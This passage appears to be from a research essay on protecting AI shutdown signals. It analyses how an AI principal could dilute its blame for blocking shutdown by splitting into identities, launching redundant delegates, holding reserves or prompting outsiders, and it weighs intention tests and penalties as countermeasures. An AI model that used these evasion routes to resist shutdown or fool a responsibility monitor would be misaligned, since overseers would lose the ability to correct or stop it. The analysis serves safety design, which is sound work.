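Counting the orders in which players can join gives a limit on how far splitting one player into two identities can lower their combined index. In any order where the original player was pivotal, the two identities can take its place in two arrangements, and one of the identities is pivotal in each. The number of pivotal orders therefore at least doubles, while the total number of orders grows by a factor of n + 1, where n is the original number of players. The combined index is thus at least 2/(n + 1) of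 the original.

Aziz and colleagues use a version of the Banzhaf index that adds up to 1 across all players. When a player splits into two, its index can at most double or fall to 1/n of its original value. They do not know whether any game reaches the lower limit.

Splitting into more identities can lower the index much further. Suppose H requires 11 units of work and two agents do 10 units each. Both are necessary, so each has a share of 1/2. If one of them divides its work among ten identities, any one of these is enough together with the other agent. As with a principal and ten redundant delegates, the other agent's share is then 10/11, which leaves the ten identities a combined share of 1/11. (Aziz and colleagues say that splitting into only two identities would increase the agent's total in such a game, but they overlook the orders in which the other agent joins last. The total actually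 falls to 1/3.)

Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz (2021) also show, in *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games*, that with larger weights the same kind of game can reduce a player's share without limit. But they conjecture that the players able to split can never lose more than half of their combined index, however they all divide themselves, and they found no counterexample in about 1.2 billion comparisons of small games. If they are right, these players can't shift more than half of their joint responsibility onto those who can't split, although one of them may shift nearly all of its own onto another.

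The example also shows that identities have to be grouped before responsibility is divided. Adding up the ten identities' shares afterwards gives only 1/11, whereas treating them as one agent from the start gives 1/2. Charging the delegates' shares back to the principal would therefore not undo this manipulation.

Gafni and colleagues note that splitting may not change a player's influence, since its identities still vote together, but can change the player's pay. Similarly, the ten identities do the same work as before, and only their score changes.

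Computational difficulty offers little protection. Aziz and colleagues proved that deciding whether any split would raise a player's index is NP-hard. Rey and Rothe (2013), in *False-Name Manipulation in Weighted Voting Games is Hard for Probabilistic Polynomial Time*, showed that the problem is probably even harder for the Shapley–Shubik index. But these results concern the worst case. When Aziz and colleagues simulated random games with 5 to 24 players and tried every split into two whole-number weights, they found one that raised the Shapley–Shubik index in over 95 per cent of games.

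Lowering the index was easier. In most of the settings Aziz and colleagues studied, more than 70 per cent of the splits reduced it, so an agent trying to avoid blame could often succeed by splitting at random. They also consider false names virtually impossible to detect in open, anonymous environments such as the internet.

### A law against splitting

US banking law addresses people who divide one act to stay below a threshold. Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government, so someone with $40,000 in cash might make five deposits of $8,000 on different days to avoid a report. This is called structuring, and it is a crime under 31 U.S.C. § 5324.

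The crime depends on purpose. A shopkeeper who deposits $8,000 every day because that is what the shop takes in has done nothing wrong, but someone who makes the same deposits to evade the report has broken the law, even if the money came from a lawful source. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors also had to prove that the defendant knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement later the same year, but prosecutors must still prove that the defendant meant to evade the report.

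A monitor that flags only launches with a degree of responsibility above 1/4 can be evaded in the same way as the reporting threshold. A rule modelled on section 5324 would penalize a principal for dividing its launches to stay below 1/4, but not for launching ten delegates because each was unreliable.

However, purpose may be hard to establish in an AI system. A system trained by trial and error might split its acts because this earned more reward during training, without representing the score as something to evade. A test of purpose could then miss the behaviour that the penalty produced.

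Banking regulations also contain a grouping rule that doesn't depend on purpose. A bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day. "On behalf of" includes transactions that hired couriers make for the owner of the money. The rule covers only what the bank knows about a single day, and the ban on structuring applies to attempts to evade it. A designer could likewise group linked launches automatically and keep a test of purpose for those the grouping misses.

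### Procedures with only one responsible agent

A designer could try to ensure that only one agent is ever responsible, instead of deciding who counts as one agent. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) investigates which decision procedures achieve this. In these procedures, agents act in turn and see all earlier moves, and each sequence of moves leads to one of at least two outcomes. An agent is responsible for the outcome if, at some point, it had a strategy that would have guaranteed a different one, whatever the others did. Diffusion occurs when two or more agents are responsible for the same outcome. Diffusion differs from dilution because responsibility here is all or nothing.

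For example, suppose the US Congress passes a bill, the President vetoes it, and Congress fails to override the veto. The President could have made the bill law by signing it, and Congress could have done so by overriding the veto, so both are responsible for its failure.

*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) gives a simpler example from Halpern. Two factories can each pollute a river, and the fish die only if both factories pollute. If both do, each could have guaranteed the fish's survival by not polluting, so both are responsible.

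Naumov and Tao prove that a procedure with two agents can avoid diffusion only if one of them is a dictator, an agent that can guarantee any outcome from the start. With more agents, the procedure must be an "elected dictatorship", in which every sequence of moves reaches a point where a single agent can choose any outcome. In their hypothetical example, a colonial assembly passes a bill and sends it either to the king, whose decision is final, or to the governor. The governor can return the bill to the assembly for a final vote or pass it on to the king. Either the king or the assembly ends up with the full decision, although no one controls the result from the start.

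The proof replaces each procedure with the smallest one that gives every agent the same powers, for instance by merging consecutive moves by the same agent. Naumov and Tao use a technique called bisimulation to show that this doesn't affect whether diffusion can occur. Now suppose agent A could take a branch on which outcome Y is impossible, but takes another, where agent B makes the last decision and picks Y over Z. A could have prevented Y by taking the first branch, and B could have prevented it by picking Z, so both are responsible. To avoid diffusion, the smallest procedure must therefore keep every outcome possible until the last decision, which means that whoever makes that decision can choose any outcome.

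If there are only two agents, we can think of them as racing to gain this power first. In a finite race of this kind, one player can always force a win, so that player is a dictator from the start.

The theorem covers only procedures in which agents take turns and see each other's moves. Naumov and Tao point out that a majority vote by paper ballot avoids diffusion without a dictator. But with three or more voters, no single voter can guarantee a different result, so by their definition nobody is responsible for the outcome.

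### Gaps, diffusion and backup safeguards

A responsibility gap is an undesirable outcome for which nobody is responsible. Jiang and Naumov illustrate it with US states where a death row prisoner escapes execution only if both a clemency board and the governor support clemency. If both refuse and the prisoner later turns out to be innocent, neither is responsible for the execution, because neither could have guaranteed a different result.

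Ten redundant delegates create the same gap, because no single delegate could have prevented H. A principal is responsible if its delegates cannot act without it, unless independent parties could also have blocked the signal. In that case, the principal also could not have guaranteed that H would not occur, so nobody is responsible.

Making agents act in turn sometimes closes a responsibility gap. In another of Jiang and Naumov's examples, Ann, Bob and Charles enter a dance contest that requires a woman and a man in matching colours, but they choose three different colours. If they chose at the same time, nobody is responsible. If Ann chose first, Bob and Charles could each have matched her, so responsibility is diffused between them. If Ann chose last, only she is responsible, because she could have matched either man. But no order closes the gap in the clemency case or makes any of ten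 redundant delegates responsible when all ten act.

Checking a procedure for diffusion or gaps can also be hard. For procedures described by compact logical formulas, Jiang and Naumov prove that checking for diffusion is among the problems believed to be harder than those in NP, and that checking for gaps is probably harder still. Surprisingly, checking that a procedure has neither is no harder than checking for diffusion alone.

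In a separate 2025 paper, which Jiang and Naumov summarize, Naumov and Tao prove that when agents know all earlier moves, the procedures without gaps are exactly the elected dictatorships. An elected dictatorship can still have diffusion, as in the Congress example. Jiang and Naumov's proof shows that a procedure avoids both gaps and diffusion only if, once an agent can guarantee that the harm won't occur, that agent's own move decides whether it does, regardless of what later agents do. Such a procedure can't include a second safeguard that could catch the first one's mistake.

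Suppose two overseers review the principal's plan in turn, and each independently fails to object to a harmful plan with probability 0.1.

| Design | Probability that the plan goes ahead | Responsible overseers if neither objects |
|---|---|---|
| Either overseer can stop the plan | 0.01 | Both |
| Only one overseer can stop it | 0.10 | That one |
| Both must object to stop it | 0.19 | Neither |

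The safest design is the only one with diffusion, and removing the diffusion makes H at least ten times as likely. Naumov and Tao worry that diffusion leads agents to blame each other, which is a real problem when investigators must pick one culprit. But if every responsible agent receives the full penalty, neither overseer gets a smaller one just because the other could also have stopped the plan. A designer therefore has good reason to accept diffusion among agents that can prevent H, and to worry more about the responsibility gap that arises when many agents can each cause it.

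## Can a penalty target the plan instead of the share?

All the repairs so far need a list of contributors, and most also need a way to count them, group them or divide responsibility among them. A designer could avoid this by asking what the principal was trying to achieve, or by penalizing H itself, whoever causes it. A test of intention catches a principal that launches ten delegates to bring about H, but not one that merely expects H to happen. A penalty on H covers both, but it gives the AI a reason to interfere with everyone else.

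### What the principal was trying to bring about

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, who measure blame by differences in probability, define intention separately. Roughly, an agent intends to affect an outcome if it would not have acted as it did had its act made no difference to that outcome. To test this, we compare the act, a, with an alternative, b, but suppose that the outcome turns out just as a would have left it. The agent intends to affect the outcome if a was better than b to begin with, but

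expected utility of a ≤ expected utility of b with the outcome fixed

The agent intends the result it likes best among those it thought possible. So a surgeon whose patient dies in a risky operation intended to affect whether the patient lived, but did not intend the death.

Suppose H is worth 1 to the principal, each delegate costs 0.01, and each channel works with probability 0.3.

| Delegates | Launch them | Launch nobody | Launch nobody, with H fixed as the launch would have left it |
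|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.290 | 0 | 0.300 |
| 10 | 0.872 | 0 | 0.972 |
| 20 | 0.799 | 0 | 0.999 |

In every row, launching is better than doing nothing only until H is settled. The principal therefore intends H, however many delegates it uses. Making every delegate necessary, or keeping nine in reserve, would not change this.

The result depends on the alternatives we consider. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man can choose between two jobs that pay the same, and takes the one that will impress his girlfriend. Compared with not working, he intends both to earn money and to impress her, but compared with the other job, he intends only to impress her. Similarly, if a principal chose between two teams of delegates that were both certain to bring about H, and we compared only the teams, the principal would not count as intending H, so the comparison has to include the option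 of launching no delegates.

We also have to judge the plan as a whole. Suppose every delegate is certain to succeed. If the principal has already decided on nine launches, the tenth adds nothing to H, so the principal does not make it in order to bring about H. The same is true of each launch when the other nine are already decided.

### More than one motive

A principal might have another reason for launching its delegates. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider Louis, who plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella are going to have lunch and gains 50 units of utility from each death. If we fix only Rufus's death, so that it happens whatever Louis does, Louis still plants the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa. A test that fixed one outcome at a time would imply that he intends neither death. They therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that removes his reason to act when we fix them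 all. That set contains both deaths, so he intends both. If he gained only from Rufus's death, fixing that death would be enough, and Sibella's would be a side effect.

Suppose that finishing a task and bringing about H are each worth 1 to the principal, and that launching is certain to achieve both but subtracts 0.1 from the total. Launching is then worth 1.9. Launching nobody is worth 1 if we fix only one of the outcomes, and 2 if we fix both. The principal therefore intends both, and cannot use the task to hide its interest in H.

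The definition can still miss an outcome that the agent wants. Suppose a student studies to get good grades, which will get her a job, and either would have been reason enough to study. Fixing the grades also settles the job, so by the definition she intends only the grades. If finishing the task is what makes the signal ineffective, a principal that wants both likewise does not intend H by the definition. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner address this by adding a variable for what the student gets from the grades themselves, such as a sense of accomplishment. Fixing that variable does not settle the job, so she intends both. A designer would have to think of the extra variable in advance.

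### When others would have caused the harm anyway

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses the same basic test but applies it to particular outcomes in particular circumstances. It also applies the test to an agent's whole policy, which suits the case of a principal that makes ten separate launches.

They illustrate two problems with the 2018 definition using a recommendation algorithm that maximizes viewing time. The algorithm can show addictive content, but it does best when a user falls asleep with the app running. Because the 2018 definition picks out the best possible result, it implies that the algorithm intends the viewing time from sleeping users, which the algorithm cannot influence, but does not intend the viewing time it gets by showing addictive content. Under the new definition, an agent intentionally causes an outcome only in circumstances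 where it believes another policy would have led to a different outcome.

This correction helps a principal that acts alongside outsiders. Suppose outsiders will block the signal with probability 0.9, and delegates now cost almost nothing. Under the 2018 definition, the principal intends H because it launches the delegates only to make H more likely. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, it intentionally causes H only when the outsiders fail to block the signal and at least one of its own channels works, which has probability 0.097. The newer definition more accurately describes what the principal caused, but the older one is more useful for judging the plan, which is the same whether or not the outsiders succeed.

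### Foreseen but not intended

People who worry that an AI will resist shutdown usually expect it to do so as a means to some other goal, and both definitions cover this case. In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, a robot resists being switched off so that it can fetch coffee. It intends every necessary step, including the resistance, because it would skip any step that was going to happen anyway.

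But suppose H is only a side effect. The principal wants to finish a task, each delegate succeeds with probability 0.3, and any delegate that succeeds also makes the signal ineffective. The principal knows this and launches ten delegates because they are unreliable. H still has probability 0.972. Settling H in advance would not change the principal's plan, but settling the task would. The principal therefore does not intend H and receives no penalty.

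This is how definitions of intention are supposed to work. In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He does not intend to destroy the car, since he would have started the fire even if it were going to be destroyed anyway. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) treats it as a fault in a logic of intention if it implies that agents intend every side effect they foresee. But a designer who wants to protect shutdown has to worry about side effects too, because an AI that blocks the signal without caring about it is hardly safer than one that wants to block it.

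Lawyers have a broader notion, indirect intent, which includes side effects that are almost certain. Someone who bombs a plane to collect the insurance on it has indirectly intended the passengers' deaths. A penalty on indirect intent would need a threshold for "almost certain". If it were 0.95, the penalty would apply to a principal with ten delegates, where H has probability 0.972, but not to one with eight, where H has probability 0.942. Adding delegates could then trigger the penalty, but a principal could still avoid it by launching only eight.

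Whether an outcome counts as a means or a side effect can also depend on the model. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where hitting one man will stop it. Whoever diverts the trolley intends only to hit the man if the model has separate variables for the hit and his death, but intends his death if a single variable covers both. Similarly, if delegates' work both finishes the task and blocks the signal, their principal could intend H in one model but not in the other.

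A principal that avoids finding out whether its delegates will block the signal doesn't intend H either.

### How to find out what an AI intends

Both definitions require a model of what the agent believes and prefers. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that agents do not really have complete probabilities and utility functions, and that constructing them takes considerable computation. Researchers also have no agreed formal definition of intention for AI. According to *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a textbook by Shoham and Leyton-Brown calls the attempt to find one "the road to hell".

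*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) considers a legal definition from Duff, under which an agent intends a result if it wants it, believes its act might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. A model-free agent, which learns by trial and error without a model of its environment, arguably has no such belief. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) instead assesses intent at the level of design, by whether an outcome is the reason the algorithm has its structure. That test would not help if the ten launches emerged during training without anyone designing them.

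Ward and colleagues propose testing an agent by guaranteeing an outcome and seeing whether the agent changes what it does. They prove that this test gives the same answer as their original definition if the agent always does what is best for it, however its environment changes, and departs from a default policy only when it strictly gains by doing so. To test the principal, investigators could simulate a permanent failure of the signal that has already happened and see whether the principal still launches ten delegates.

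The results can be hard to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive when Ward and colleagues asked it to, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make the explosive. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. But the added sentence also named the explosive, so GPT-4 may only then have recognized what it was translating, or may have given more weight to avoiding harm. Telling a principal that the signal has failed might also make it more cautious about shutdown in general. And a principal with two motives, each sufficient for launching, would keep launching until investigators fixed both outcomes. Ward and colleagues say that checking every combination is infeasible in practice.

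Carey and Everitt defined their version of corrigibility by behaviour instead of intention, partly because a behavioural definition is easier to test. Testing it requires neither access to the system's internals nor the assumption that the system maximizes utility.

### Penalizing the harm itself

The designer could instead ignore who did what and have the principal maximize

expected reward − λ × P(H)

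Suppose again that the principal gains 1 if at least one channel works, whether because it wants H or because it wants the task done, and that each delegate costs 0.01. If λ is 2, the principal's expected payoff is 0 with no delegates, −0.31 with one and −1.07 with ten. Adding a delegate never reduces the penalty, whatever the value of λ. Holding delegates in reserve, planning to retry or posing as several agents doesn't reduce it either, unless doing so makes H less likely.

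The principal also can't lower this penalty by dividing its plan into steps, although it can lower its blameworthiness that way. If it first persuades outsiders to act and then launches its delegates, the penalty covers the whole rise in the probability of H. Outsiders it did not influence still lower the penalty for launching, though, just as they lower blameworthiness.

The main drawback of this approach is that it can give the principal an incentive to interfere. According to *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), an added reward creates an interference incentive if an agent with no other reward could do better than its default course of action, such as doing nothing. A penalty on H creates this incentive whenever the principal could make H less likely by controlling somebody else. If outsiders will cause H with probability 0.9 and λ is 2, the principal would give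 up as much as 1.8 in reward to stop them.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated the problem in a simple simulated restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, and the agent has to reach a goal square. It can get there just as quickly without touching the sushi. But if it is penalized for any irreversible change from the starting state, it takes the sushi off the belt, because the person eating it would be irreversible.

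Some interference to protect a shutdown signal would be welcome. Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible system to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. But the principal would also have a reason to restrict any other AI that might one day block the signal, and to obstruct engineers who wanted to take it out of service.

Anthropic rejects this kind of goal for the hard constraints in its constitution for Claude models. The constraints restrict what Claude does and do not require it to prevent others from doing the same. Anthropic accepts that Claude should not undermine appropriate human oversight even to stop someone else's bioweapons attack, because it wants the constraints to be predictable and reliable. Claude can also always comply with all of them by refusing to act, whereas refusing to act would not protect it from a penalty on H.

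### Comparing the harm with inaction

As with blameworthiness, a designer can remove the incentive to interfere by comparing what the principal did with doing nothing. But this creates another problem, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. In a second simulation, an agent is rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it reaches the end and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent puts the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward. A principal rewarded for repairing a failing signal could likewise repair it and then launch delegates against it. H would be no more likely than if the principal had never acted, so the principal would not be penalized.

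Krakovna and colleagues avoid offsetting by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step, given everything the agent has already done. The launch would then count in full, because the signal was working by then. The comparison must also include later effects. Otherwise the principal could tell its delegates to act later, and H would seem no more likely at the moment of each launch.

### Charging for everything it created or instructed

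A designer who wants to avoid both investigating intentions and encouraging interference could use an intermediate rule. This rule assigns the principal the full charge of 1 whenever H comes through an agent that the principal created or instructed, or through one that such an agent created or instructed.

Under this rule, adding delegates no longer dilutes the charge, and the charge doesn't depend on whether the principal wanted H or gave vague instructions. The rule also requires less evidence than scoring the principal and its delegates as one unit. If all ten delegates succeed but investigators can link only one to the principal, the unit's degree of responsibility is 1/10, but this rule still imposes the full charge. The expected charge for ordinary delegation stays small. If each of ten delegates had a one-in-a-thousand chance of blocking the signal by accident, it would be about 0.01.

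The table compares this rule with a fixed penalty of 1 for intending H (under the 2018 definition) and with a penalty on H itself (λ = 1). In the table's last case, the principal publicly explains how to block the signal, hoping someone will, and someone does with probability 0.5.

| Case | Charge for intending H | Penalty on H itself | Charge for H through its own delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launches ten delegates to bring about H | 1 | 0.972 | 0.972 |
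| Launches ten delegates for a task, foreseeing H | 0 | 0.972 | 0.972 |
| Keeps ten delegates in reserve in case outsiders fail, to secure H | 1 | 0.997 | 0.097 |
| Does nothing while outsiders cause H with probability 0.9 | 0 | 0.900 | 0 |
| Explains how to block the signal, hoping someone will | 1 | 0.500 | 0 |

The intermediate rule leaves two of these plans largely or wholly unpenalized. A principal with delegates in reserve is penalized only if the outsiders fail, so it gains by helping them succeed, as long as it doesn't instruct them. The designer could penalize it whenever H occurs while its delegates stand ready, which would raise the expected penalty to 0.997. That would restore the incentive to stop the outsiders, but only for a principal that already has delegates in place, and that principal could avoid the penalty by recalling them.

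The public explanation is harder to handle, because the principal neither created nor instructed whoever uses it. Extending the rule to anyone the principal encouraged or informed would cover this case, but it would also penalize a researcher's assistant that published a warning about the same weakness.

The rule can also penalize the principal too much. Like grouping by common creation, it penalizes the principal for what a stolen subagent does. This gives the principal a reason to guard what it creates, which is useful up to a point, but no precaution would be completely effective. The principal also receives the full penalty for H if outsiders would have caused H at the same moment, even though it could not have prevented the harm.
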